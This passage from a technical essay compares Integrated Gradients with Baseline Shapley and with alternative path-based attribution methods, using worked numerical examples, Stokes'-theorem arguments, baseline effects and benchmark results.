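With more features, the paths no longer lie in a plane, and Ward and colleagues turn to Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral around a closed loop to an integral over a surface bounded by that loop. They take the vector field whose first component is the slope ∂f/∂x₁ and whose other components are zero. The integral of this field along a path is the attribution of x₁. Going out along one path and back along another makes a loop, so the difference between the two attributions of x₁ equals the flux of the field's curl through any surface stretched between the paths. For three features the curl is

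(0, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₃, −∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂)

Only mixed partial derivatives that involve x₁ appear here. A change of path can therefore alter the attribution of x₁ only through interactions that include x₁, not through an interaction between x₂ and x₃ alone. If every mixed partial derivative is zero, the function is additive and all paths give the same attributions. If only two features move and f₁₂ is a constant c, switching paths shifts credit by c times the area between the paths.

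### When the edge paths average out to the straight line

Baseline Shapley averages over all n! edge paths. With two features, there are two paths, one with nothing below it and one with the whole rectangle below it. Averaging them gives each feature half of the interaction term, regardless of where in the rectangle f₁₂ is large. IG gives the same answer only if the diagonal also cuts the integral of f₁₂ in half. It does whenever f₁₂ is constant, as it is for the product x₁x₂, because the diagonal halves the rectangle's area.

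Ward and colleagues' theorem extends this to any number of features for models that consist of a constant, functions of single features and products of two features. Their proof pairs each order of the features with its reverse and shows that the surfaces between the two resulting edge paths and the straight line cancel out.

Reversing the order of the features turns an edge path into its mirror image through the centre of the box. With three features going from 0 to 1, the order 1, 2, 3 passes through (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the order 3, 2, 1 passes through their mirror images, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The slope of a sum of two-feature products is a linear function of position, so its average over a point and that point's mirror image is the slope at the centre. Averaged over the two paths, a feature's attribution is therefore the slope at the centre times the distance the feature moves.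 The straight line is its own mirror image and gives the same result. For 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂, the slopes at the centre are 2 + 4/2 = 4 and 1 + 4/2 = 3, which are the attributions from both methods.

The argument fails for 4x₁x₂² because the slope for x₁, 4x₂², is curved in x₂. The edge paths change x₁ while x₂ is fixed at either 0 or 1, where the slopes are 0 and 4, for an average of 2. Along the straight line, x₂ takes every value from 0 to 1, and the average slope is 4/3.

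Products of more than two features also have curved slopes along the line, yet Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the methods still agree on them, provided that no feature appears twice in the same product. The slope of x₁x₂…xₙ with respect to one feature is the product of the others. On the straight line at time t, each of the others has the value (1 − t)x'ᵢ + txᵢ. Multiplying these out produces one term for each coalition S of the other features, in which the members of S have their explained values and the rest have their baseline values. The weight of that term is

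t^|S| × (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|)

and the integral of this weight from 0 to 1 is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, exactly the factor in the Shapley formula.

To interpret this, suppose each feature arrives at an independent random time between 0 and 1, so that at time t each of the others has already arrived with probability t. If the model is linear in every feature separately, the slope with respect to a feature at time t on the diagonal equals the average change that feature would cause by arriving then. For x₁x₂x₃, with all features going from 0 to 1, each feature's slope is t², which integrates to 1/3, the probability that the feature arrives last.

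Because each method is linear in the function it explains, the methods also agree on any sum of such products and smooth functions of single features. They can disagree only when a feature interacts with others and its effect within that interaction is curved, kinked or discontinuous.

Feng and colleagues also give both attributions for β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂² with any baseline. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves a simple expression for how much more x₁ gets from Baseline Shapley than from IG:

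β₁₂ × (x₁ − x'₁) × (x₂ − x'₂)² / 6

In the running example, this gap is 4/6, the difference between 4 and 3.33. Moving the baseline halfway to the input being explained, to (0.5, 0.5), divides the gap by eight, to 0.08, while the total change only falls from 7 to 5. So the two methods can give nearly the same attributions for a small change and still rank the features differently for a large one.

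### Many small steps

Baseline Shapley moves each feature in a single jump. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that dividing the jumps into smaller ones leads to IG. Each feature's jump becomes m equal steps, and each step counts as a separate player. The feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. Each order of the steps gives a staircase path from the baseline to the explained input.

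With two steps for each feature, the running example has six possible staircases, all equally likely. A step of 1/2 in x₁ at height x₂ adds 1/2 × 4x₂² to x₁'s credit from the interaction term. This amount is 0 at the bottom, 0.5 halfway up and 2 at the top.

| Staircase (R: x₁ moves right, U: x₂ moves up) | Share of the interaction term for x₁ |
|---|---|
| R R U U | 0 |
| R U R U | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
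| R U U R | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| U R R U | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| U R U R | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| U U R R | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The average is 10/6, or about 1.67, compared with 2 for a single jump. For any m, a given step of x₁ is equally likely to find x₂ at each of the heights 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. Averaging 4x₂² over these heights gives x₁

4 × (1/3 + 1/(6m))

which falls from 2 at m = 1 towards IG's 4/3.

| Steps per feature | x₁ | x₂ |
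|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| 50 | 3.35 | 3.65 |
| Limit (IG) | 3.33 | 3.67 |

The ranking therefore depends on the number of steps. x₁ ranks first with three steps or fewer, ties with x₂ at four, and ranks second with five or more. For a plain product x₁x₂, the average height is 1/2 for every m, so the number of steps makes no difference.

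The staircases approach the diagonal because, after any given fraction of all the steps, each feature has probably taken about that fraction of its own, just as the top half of a well-shuffled deck has about as many red cards as black ones. Belahcen and Mussard prove this by showing that a feature with m steps has a probability of at most 2exp(−2mε²) of ever deviating from the common fraction by ε or more. With 1,000 steps, the probability of a deviation of ten percentage points or more is less than one in 200 million. If the slopes are continuous, those along a typical staircase are then close to those on the diagonal, and the Shapley sum approaches IG's integral.

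Belahcen and Mussard's method, Aumann-SHAP, builds a separate grid for each interaction term, so a user can see how each term divides. With one step per feature, it gives equal shares. It treats every step as a player, so two features with 50 steps each have 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions of steps. But the output depends only on how many steps each feature has taken, which leaves 51 × 51 = 2,601 cases. On a test function with the same interaction, x₁x₂² + x₃, they report shares of 0.333 and 0.667 at 50 steps. The formula above gives 0.337 and 0.663, so their figures are rounded slightly toward the limit.

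Adding more players, each with less influence, also leads to the diagonal. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural networks whose input is a function over space, such as an airflow, sampled at points on a grid. Each point is a player, so a finer grid has more players. A random coalition of very many points contains nearly the same fraction of every region, so the Shapley values depend on how the output responds when the whole input is partly present. Aumann and Shapley designed their value for this situation. For a one-dimensional fluid equation, the paper compares estimated Shapley values on grids of 32 and 128 points with the Aumann-Shapley value predicted by its own network. After rescaling for the number of points, the Shapley values were closer to the prediction on the finer grid.

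One can also connect the two methods without dividing any feature into steps. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, put the features in random order and move them in blocks, with all the features in a block moving together along a straight line. Blocks of one feature give Baseline Shapley, and one block of all n features gives IG. They use blocks for speed, because even an image of 28 × 28 pixels has about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ orders, and larger blocks mean fewer steps for each sampled order.

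With intermediate block sizes, adding a feature that the model does not use can change the attributions of the other features. In the running example, blocks of two give the same attributions as IG, 3.33 for x₁ and 3.67 for x₂. If we add an unused third feature, the first block is equally likely to be any of the three pairs. If it is {1, 2}, the interaction term divides as in IG, with 1/3 for x₁. If it is {1, 3}, then x₂ moves last and x₁ gets none of the term, and if it is {2, 3}, then x₁ moves last and gets all of it. On average x₁ gets 4/9 of the term, and the attributions become 3.78 and 3.22. The unused feature gets zero, as the dummy axiom requires, but adding it reverses the ranking of the other two. Under Baseline Shapley and IG, an unused feature does not affect the other attributions. A user who fixes the block size should therefore also keep the list of features fixed.

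### Shares in proportion to exponents

For a product of powers, the straight line leads to a rule that needs no integration. Take the monomial

x₁^m₁ × x₂^m₂ × … × xₙ^mₙ

with a baseline of zero, and let M be the sum of the exponents. The slope with respect to xᵢ is mᵢ times the monomial divided by xᵢ. At time t on the straight line, every feature is t times its final value, so the slope is t^(M − 1) times its final value. Multiplying by the distance xᵢ and integrating gives feature i a fraction mᵢ/M of the total. For x₁x₂² the fractions are 1/3 and 2/3.

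Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use an extreme case to argue for this rule. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), the output is 2¹⁰¹. IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while Baseline Shapley gives half to each. They call the equal split "unsophisticated" and consider IG's much more equitable. IG's split does reflect local sensitivity, because near the explained input a 1% change in x₁ has about 100 times the effect of a 1% change in x₂. But setting either feature to zero removes the entire output, whatever the exponent. IG's split also depends on the scale used to record x₁. If the feature is z = x₁¹⁰⁰ instead, the model is the product zx₂ and IG splits the output equally.

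The monomial rule also applies to the many smooth functions that equal their Taylor series around the baseline, which is an infinite sum of monomials in the distances xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Linearity alone covers only finite sums, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a continuity condition, which requires the attributions of the partial sums to approach those of the full function as the series gets longer. Under linearity and this condition, a method's treatment of monomials determines its attributions for all these functions. IG is then the method that divides each term of the series in proportion to its exponents.

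The cube (x₁ + x₂)³ with explained input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0) is a good test, because it expands into

x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³ = 125 + 75 + 15 + 1 = 216

The main effects are 125 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and the interaction term is 75 + 15 = 90. Baseline Shapley divides the 90 equally, so x₁ gets 125 + 45 = 170 and x₂ gets 1 + 45 = 46. IG gives x₁ two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, which is 55, and gives x₂ the other 35. The IG attributions are therefore 125 + 55 = 180 for x₁ and 1 + 35 = 36 for x₂.

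| Path | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 125 | 91 |
| x₂ first | 215 | 1 |
| Average of both (Baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| Straight line (IG) | 180 | 36 |
| Equal speed | 212 | 4 |

IG divides the credit 5 to 1, the same ratio as the feature values. The cube depends only on the sum of the features, so the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are equal at every point, and each feature gets credit in proportion to the distance it moves. Sundararajan and Najmi find this "a bit more principled" than the Shapley result. If the two features are amounts of the same thing, such as two deposits in one account, it's hard to defend any other ratio, because a unit of one is indistinguishable from a unit of the other.

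The last row of the table shows that even this intuition does not determine the path. All features advance at the same speed, and each stops when it reaches its final value. Economists call this method serial cost sharing, and Ward and colleagues list it as an alternative to the straight line. Both features first rise to 1 together, which produces 8 and gives each of them 4. Then x₁ continues alone from 1 to 5 and receives the remaining 208. While both features are moving, a unit of x₁ receives exactly as much credit as a unit of x₂ on this path too, but x₂ stops before the steep part of the cube begins.

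### Creases and jumps

The area picture still works when the slope changes abruptly. The slope of min(x₁, x₂) with respect to x₁ is 1 where x₁ is the smaller feature and 0 where it is the larger. It changes only on the crease x₁ = x₂, so the whole interaction lies on that line. With explained input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both main effects are 0 and the interaction term is 1. Inside the rectangle, the crease runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The straight path to (5, 1) is flatter, so the whole crease lies above it and IG gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

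Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because the output is zero at every corner except (5, 1). The preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives 2.5 and −1.5, which are wrong under its own definition of Baseline Shapley. Those values would follow if an absent feature dropped out of the minimum instead of taking its baseline value of 0. Then v(1) would be 5 and v(2) would be 1. Adding x₁ would change the output by 5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 2.5. Adding x₂ would change it by 1 when it comes first and 1 − 5 = −4 when it comes second, which averages to −1.5. The preprint explains the signs by saying that x₁ tries to raise the minimum and x₂ tries to lower it, which makes sense only if x₂ can be missing from the comparison.

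Schut and colleagues prove that Baseline Shapley never gives a negative attribution when the function does not decrease on the way from the baseline to the explained input. Raising either feature never lowers their minimum, so Baseline Shapley cannot give −1.5, which confirms the correction.

The minimum also shows a weakness of the straight line, since two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs can get opposite explanations. IG gives all the credit to x₂ at (1.01, 1) and all of it to x₁ at (0.99, 1), while Baseline Shapley gives each feature about half in both cases. At (1, 1), the line runs along the crease where x₁ = x₂ and IG is undefined, but the staircases of the previous construction still give each feature 1/2, by symmetry, for any number of steps.

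Such creases are common in practice. Feng and colleagues note that the maximum of two features arises naturally in networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. The maximum equals x₁ + x₂ − min(x₁, x₂), so its attributions follow by linearity from those of the minimum. At (5, 1), IG gives 5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while Baseline Shapley gives them 4.5 and 0.5.

Decision trees have jumps instead of creases. Ward and colleagues handle them with Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG), which extends IG by also assigning credit for jumps along the straight line. If the line crosses one feature's threshold, that feature gets credit for the whole jump. If it crosses several features' thresholds at the same point, GIG averages over the orders in which the features could cross, as the Shapley value does.

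For example, a tree might output 1 if x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₂ passes its threshold first, but the output stays at 0 until x₁ passes 0.5, so x₁ gets all the credit. If the threshold for x₂ were 0.8, x₂ would get all the credit, and if it were 0.5, they would get half each. Baseline Shapley gives half each in all three cases because the corner values are the same. In terms of areas, the whole interaction is concentrated at the single point where the thresholds meet, and the split depends only on which side of the path that point is on.

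### What the points in between stand for

The thresholds in this tree matter only if a feature can be partway between its two values. Ward and colleagues compare Baseline Shapley to adding players to a sports team, where each player is either on the team or not. They recommend Baseline Shapley when features can only switch completely from one value to another, and the straight line when a gradual change is meaningful. When neither has a clear meaning, they prefer the straight line because it usually stays closer to the training data, and they support this with experiments on simulated data.

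For images, the two methods query the model on very different pictures. With a black baseline, the straight line passes through dimmer versions of the photograph, while the edge paths pass through patchworks in which some pixels are black and the rest are at full brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these patchworks, which may be unlike anything in the training data, could distort the attributions. Dimmed photographs are at least recognizable, but the training data may not include them either.

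Categorical features pose the opposite difficulty, because the straight line passes through values that do not exist. Belahcen and Mussard propose blending the model's outputs for the two real categories instead of running the model on a value between them. A quarter of the way along, the blended output is three quarters of the first category's output plus one quarter of the second's. But this makes the output linear in that feature. If every feature in a group is categorical, the blended output is linear in each of them separately, so by the argument about products, their shares are equal however fine the grid is.

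In the loan example, the applicant's score rises when both the checking account and the credit history change, and Aumann-SHAP gives the account the larger part of the joint effect. It can split the effect unequally only if it runs the model on intermediate values of at least one of the two features. The split is therefore only as meaningful as those values, and an applicant either has a checking account or does not, with no values in between.

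## Can a better path than the straight line be found?

Other paths can produce cleaner attribution maps, and several score better than the straight line on image benchmarks. But none of them establishes how an interaction term should be divided, and most violate an axiom that the straight line satisfies.

Researchers look for other paths for two reasons. The straight line can pass through inputs unlike any training data, such as dimmed photographs. It can also pass through long stretches where the output is saturated (hardly changes) but the slopes for single features stay large. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues showed this second problem in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), using an image classifier with a black baseline. For one photograph, the output was nearly constant over the last 70% of the line, but the slopes remained high. In that stretch, the contributions of different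 pixels almost cancel, so they barely affect the total. But the contributions of a single pixel often don't cancel along the line, because its slopes at successive points are correlated, and irrelevant pixels end up with sizeable attributions. A completeness check cannot detect this noise, because it sums to about zero across pixels.

### Routes that do not depend on the model

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image being explained and gradually sharpens it. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) chose blurring because it only removes structure. As the blur increases, a local peak in brightness never rises and a local dip never deepens. Fading to black deepens dips, and fading to random noise creates new peaks, which the model may mistake for features of the image.

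The route also usefully orders image features from coarse to fine. For the label "Maltese dog", most of the prediction built up in the last, sharpest part of the route, while for "steel arch bridge" it built up earlier, when only coarse shapes were visible. Interactions complicate this reading, because an effect that needs both coarse shapes and fine detail appears late and counts as fine detail.

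Blur IG is a path method with a fixed route for each image, so it satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy. It does not satisfy symmetry, because two equally bright pixels can have different neighbours and so change differently along the route. Xu and colleagues accept this, arguing that symmetry makes sense only for inputs without geometry. The blurred image serves as a baseline, although they say the method needs none. Apart from edge effects, blurring leaves an evenly coloured image unchanged, so the total to divide is 0 and every pixel gets 0, whatever the model predicts.

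On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738 and IG with a black baseline scored 0.710 at separating pixels inside a human-drawn box from those outside, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 141 retina scans, the scores were 0.831 and 0.828, respectively. These scores measure agreement with human annotations, but a model may also use the background. A single example is more informative about the model. Only Blur IG highlighted the printed label on a carton classified as "eggnog", and the model classified similar containers without the label as "water jug".

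Another path follows a learned data manifold. A generative model turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the images it can produce form a curved surface, the manifold, within the space of all possible images. Manifold Integrated Gradients (Zaher et al., 2024) follows a geodesic, or shortest path, along this surface. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025), the images along the path stay realistic, but the user has to train the generative model and retrain the classifier on its reconstructions. Linearity holds if the generative model is fixed, but a generative model trained on other data would give another path and could divide the same interaction term differently.

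### Moving the flattest features first

Guided IG, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, adapts the path to the model. At each step it moves only the features with the smallest absolute slopes, in practice the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final values. It aims to change each pixel while the output is insensitive to it.

In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes at the start are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Therefore x₂ moves first, and its slope stays at 1 all the way. Then x₁ moves with a slope of 6. The attributions are 6 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the same as for the edge path that moves x₂ first, so x₁ gets the whole interaction term of 4.

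Suppose we add 2x₂ to the model. This term involves only x₂, so linearity would require attributions of 6 and 3. But the starting slopes are now 2 and 3, so x₁ moves first and Guided IG returns 2 and 7. Adding 2x₂ has shifted the entire interaction effect from x₁ to x₂. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity for further study, but this example shows that their method is not additive. Additivity fails because Guided IG's path depends on the model, whereas an integral is linear in the model only when the path is fixed.

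Guided IG's attributions also depend on the units of the features. Recording x₁ on a scale from 0 to 4 lowers its starting slope from 2 to 0.5, so x₁ then moves first and the attributions for the original model become 2 and 5. Pixels share a unit, so this dependence is mainly a problem for tabular data. IG's attributions don't change when a feature is rescaled. Guided IG does keep completeness and dummy, and Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it keeps symmetry.

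Guided IG was tested by the same comparison with human annotations. For the Inception network on ImageNet, Guided IG scored 0.712, Blur IG 0.662 and IG 0.655. On retina scans, Guided IG scored 0.619, below a simple edge detector at 0.643 and IG at 0.833. Forcing its route to meet the straight line at 20 intermediate points, called anchors, raised its score to 0.863. The anchors bring the route closer to IG's, so the best result on this dataset came from a compromise between the two methods.

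A second test applied the methods along closed loops, from an image through two random points and back. Kapishnikov and colleagues take zero as the correct attribution for each pixel, and Guided IG's squared error against that value was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than IG's. However, IG's nonzero attributions can come from interactions between features rather than noise. For x₁x₂, IG on the straight-sided loop from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and back gives −1/2 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂. By the area derivation, these values come from the interaction inside the triangle.

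### The path of least resistance

Geodesic IG also uses the model to choose the route, but does so by changing how distance is measured. Salek and Enguehard define the length of a small step as the size of the change in output it causes. A route's length is then the total amount the output rises and falls along it. The method looks for the shortest route, which they present as a way to avoid regions with steep slopes.

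Many paths tie under this definition. The length is at least |f(x) − f(x')|, and any path on which the output never reverses direction attains this minimum. In the running example, the output rises throughout on the straight line and on both edge paths. All three have length 7, so the definition gives no basis for choosing among their attributions of (3.33, 3.67), (2, 5) and (6, 1).

Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that their distance is degenerate, meaning that some movements have zero length. Paths can therefore tie for shortest, and their practical solvers break the ties. For models with few features, they sample points, connect near neighbours, and find the shortest path through the resulting graph. For images, they start from the straight line and adjust it to avoid steep regions while staying close to the line. This procedure does not minimise the length they define, and it can shift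 the ends of the path slightly.

The routes may also leave the box between the baseline and the explained input. Salek and Enguehard show a photograph of black jets. IG with a black baseline gives the jets no credit because their pixels do not change, but Geodesic IG does credit them. These pixels can receive credit only if the route changes them from black to another value and then returns them to black.

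For the product x₁x₂, moving from (0, 1) to (1, 1), such a detour can shift all the credit from x₁ to x₂. On the straight line, x₂ never changes, so x₁ gets the full increase of 1. The detour lowers x₂ to 0, raises x₁ to 1, and then raises x₂ back to 1. The output rises only in the last step, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Both routes have length 1. Changing the baseline would address the problem more directly, though it may be sensible to credit the black jets.

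### Should attributions be allowed to cancel?

Salek and Enguehard support their method with a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness:

|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ| = |f(x) − f(x')|

For a complete method, this means that no attribution may have the opposite sign to the total change. The motivation came from a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. IG gave some points large attributions of opposite sign, although the classifier's output was nearly constant across the whole crescent.

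Their theorem covers smooth routes and continuously differentiable models whose slopes are all zero at most at isolated points along the route. It also assumes that a geodesic exists and that each feature's contribution varies continuously. According to the theorem, a route satisfies the axiom under these conditions if and only if it is the geodesic.

The model f = x₁ − x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is a simple test. It is additive, so every route gives attributions of 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 2, while the output change is 0, so no route satisfies the axiom. The straight line keeps the output constant, so its length is 0 and it is a shortest route. The slopes are also never zero, so the model meets all the conditions even though the conclusion is false.

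The proof uses "geodesic" differently, to mean a route that always moves in the direction of the gradient (the list of slopes). From (0, 0), such a route can move only along the line through (1, −1), so it never reaches (1, 1). In this sense, no geodesic connects the two points, and the theorem does not apply to the example. Salek and Enguehard also suggest adding a small amount of ordinary distance to remove the degeneracy. The shortest route for this model is then the straight line, which still gives attributions of 1 and −1.

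The other direction of the theorem is also false. In the running example, IG's attributions of 3.33 and 3.67 satisfy the axiom, but the straight line does not follow the gradient, which is (2, 1) at the start. One part of the theorem is still true. If a path follows the gradient all the way up or down, every feature's contribution has the same sign, so no contributions cancel.

The axiom is therefore unsuitable as a general requirement. If a higher income raises a credit score by 10 and a higher debt lowers it by 4 in an additive model, every path method attributes 10 to income and −4 to debt, and the applicant would want to see both. Cancellation is more suspicious when it comes from an interaction, as when IG attributes −1/6 to x₁ and 1/6 to x₂ for x₁x₂(x₂ − 1).

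Salek and Enguehard compared methods on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, hiding the highest-ranked pixels and recording how far the predicted probability fell. Averaged over different amounts of hiding, the fall was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. They give no confidence intervals. Each Geodesic IG explanation took about 14 minutes, compared with about one second for IG.

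### A path through the predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) plans the path in terms of the model's predictions. Its reference is a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability. Taking the square root of each probability places the reference and the actual prediction on a sphere, and the method follows the shortest arc between them, called the Fisher-Rao geodesic. With two classes, the arc from certainty to 50% passes through about 85% at its midpoint, while a straight line would pass through 75%.

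The algorithm then changes the image step by step so that the model's predictions roughly follow the arc. It limits the size of each step and favours smooth changes to the image. Finally, it integrates the slopes of the explained class's score along this path of images.

The algorithm produces its own baseline image, so no one has to choose one, but the image differs from model to model. The attributions explain the change from that final image, whose prediction may not be uniform. Their total can also be inaccurate because the steps are finite. The average relative error was about 1% for the ResNet-18 network but 42% for ResNet-50. Linearity fails for the same reason as in Guided IG. The path also depends on the probabilities of all classes, so a change to the "dog" score can alter the explanation of an unchanged "cat" score.

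Martino and Tschiatschek compared the methods on six ImageNet networks. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution and deletion blurs them in that order, while magnitude alignment also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. Their results for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Magnitude alignment, insertion (higher is better) |
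|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.481 | 0.226 | 0.516 |
| Guided IG | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.551 |
| Blur IG | 0.621 | 0.128 | 0.619 |
| Manifold IG | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.527 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.527 | 0.159 | 0.523 |
| FRInGe | 0.581 | 0.161 | 0.648 |

Martino and Tschiatschek point out that Blur IG's lead in the first two columns may partly reflect the test, which also blurs images. FRInGe had the best magnitude alignment for insertion on five of the six networks. With the smoothing switched off, however, a version that followed the arc by ordinary gradient steps had slightly higher magnitude alignment than the Fisher-Rao version on all six networks. The main results therefore come in large part from the preference for smooth images, not from the geometry alone. FRInGe took between 44 and 319 seconds per image, about 5 to 22 times as long as IG.

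### Giving up the total

Some methods keep the straight line but weight its segments unequally. Path-weighted IG multiplies the slopes at time t by a weight g(t). Linearity and dummy still hold if the weights do not depend on the model, but completeness generally fails because g(t) also multiplies the change in output at each t.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gets such weights by averaging IG over baselines drawn at random from the line. The slopes at time t count only for baselines that lie before t, so g(t) is the probability of drawing one of those. With uniform sampling, g(t) = t, and the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output along the line. This total is coherent, but it differs from that of standard IG, which is f(x) minus the output at the original baseline.

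Kamalov and colleagues prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance due to random noise in the slopes to one third, and simulations with three small functions give the same result. But uniform sampling also shrinks the attributions, by half for a linear model. Dividing IG's attributions by two would cut the variance further, to one quarter. Relative to the size of the attributions, uniform sampling therefore makes the noise about 15% larger for a linear model.

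*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines coalitions with straight lines. For each feature, it draws a coalition with the Shapley probabilities, moves the coalition and the feature together in a straight line from their baseline values, and credits the feature with its own part of the change. For a product of k features with a baseline of zero, a feature gets credit only if the other k − 1 are in the coalition, which has probability 1/k. It then gets 1/k of the joint change. Each feature therefore receives 1/k² of the product, and all k together receive only 1/k. This leaves half of a two-way product and two thirds of a three-way product unassigned.

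Path sampling and GRALIS lose different parts of the total of 7 in the running example:

| Method | Main effects credited to x₁, x₂ | Interaction credited to x₁, x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2, 1 | 1.33, 2.67 | 7 |
| Path-sampled IG, uniform | 1, 0.5 | 1, 2 | 4.5 |
| GRALIS, coalitions not reweighted | 2, 1 | 0.67, 1.33 | 5 |

Path sampling keeps half of the main effects but three quarters of the interaction term, because the interaction builds up late on the line. GRALIS keeps the main effects in full. Its standard version also gives extra weight to coalitions close to the baseline, which usually moves the attributions further from completeness. On breast-tissue images, Fanale reports a gap of about 0.40 between the sum of the attributions and the change in output.

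For models that are linear in each feature separately, Fanale shows that the exact amount missing is the sum of (1 − 1/k) times each interaction term of k features. In a three-feature test with a total of 11, the attributions sum to 8.5, and the formula gives the missing 2.5. It does not determine which features should receive that amount. In the running example, GRALIS leaves 2 units unassigned. Dividing them in the same ratio as the interaction credit already given yields IG's attributions, 3.33 and 3.67. Dividing them equally yields 3.67 and 3.33, which reverses the ranking.

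## How does the baseline change the amount of interaction to be shared?

The path and the sharing rule divide an interaction term, but the baseline determines how large that term is. The product x₁x₂ is the simplest case. With explained input (1, 1) and baseline (b₁, b₂), the four corner outputs are

v(∅) = b₁b₂, v(1) = b₂, v(2) = b₁, v(12) = 1

Subtracting them in the usual way gives

main effect of x₁ = b₂(1 − b₁)

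main effect of x₂ = b₁(1 − b₂)

interaction term = 1 − b₁ − b₂ + b₁b₂ = (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

With a baseline of (0, 0), the whole increase of 1 is interaction. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the increase is 0.75, made up of two main effects of 0.25 each and an interaction term of 0.25. With a baseline of (1, 0), the increase is 1 again, but all of it is the main effect of x₂, so there is no interaction to share.

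In the area picture, the mixed partial derivative of x₁x₂ is 1, so the interaction term is the area of the rectangle, which is zero if either feature doesn't move. The term can also change sign. From the baseline (2, 0), x₁ falls while x₂ rises, so the interaction term is −1, and the main effects are 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Sharing the interaction equally then gives −0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂.

If both baseline values equal b, interaction makes up (1 − b)/(1 + b) of the total. This share is 100% at b = 0, a third at b = 0.5 and about 5% at b = 0.9. With a baseline close to the explained input, there is little interaction for complete methods to divide differently, but the attributions also explain a smaller change in the output. At b = 0.9, the total is only 0.19.

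### The running example from other baselines

The function 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂², with explained input (1, 1), behaves in the same way.

| Baseline | Total | Main effects of x₁, x₂ | Interaction | Baseline Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7 | 2, 1 | 4 | 4, 3 | 3.33, 3.67 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 6.19 | 1.69, 1.69 | 2.81 | 3.09, 3.09 | 2.81, 3.38 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 2.25, 2.75 | 2.17, 2.83 |
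| (1, 0) | 5 | 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 6, 0 | 0 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) reverses Baseline Shapley's ranking, even though the model, the explained input and the sharing rule stay the same. With two features, equal sharing gives each the same part of the interaction, so the main effects alone decide the ranking. The main effect of x₂ includes nothing from 4x₁x₂² when x₁ starts at 0, but when x₁ starts at 0.5, it includes part of that term and becomes larger than the main effect of x₁. IG ranks x₂ first from both baselines, so its ranking differs from Baseline Shapley's at (0, 0) and matches it at (0.5, 0.5).

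Changing the baseline can also change an attribution's sign. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) and explain its output at (3, 4). From the baseline (2, 3), the output goes from 0 to w. This change is entirely due to interaction, and each feature gets w/2. From the baseline (1, 1), the output goes from 2w to w. The main effects are −4w and −3w, the interaction term is 6w, and the Shapley values are −w and 0. Ren and colleagues also prove that if m baseline values in such a product differ from the values that make their factors zero, the single interaction can turn into as many as 2ᵐ terms.

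### A feature at its baseline value gets no credit

IG gives zero attribution to a feature whose value is the same in the input and the baseline, like the black jets in Salek and Enguehard's photograph. Baseline Shapley does too, because adding the feature to a coalition leaves the model's input unchanged.

Consider a two-pixel edge detector, x₁(1 − x₂), where 0 is black and 1 is white. It responds when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark. For the explained input (1, 0), IG and Baseline Shapley agree from each of these baselines:

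| Baseline | Total | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

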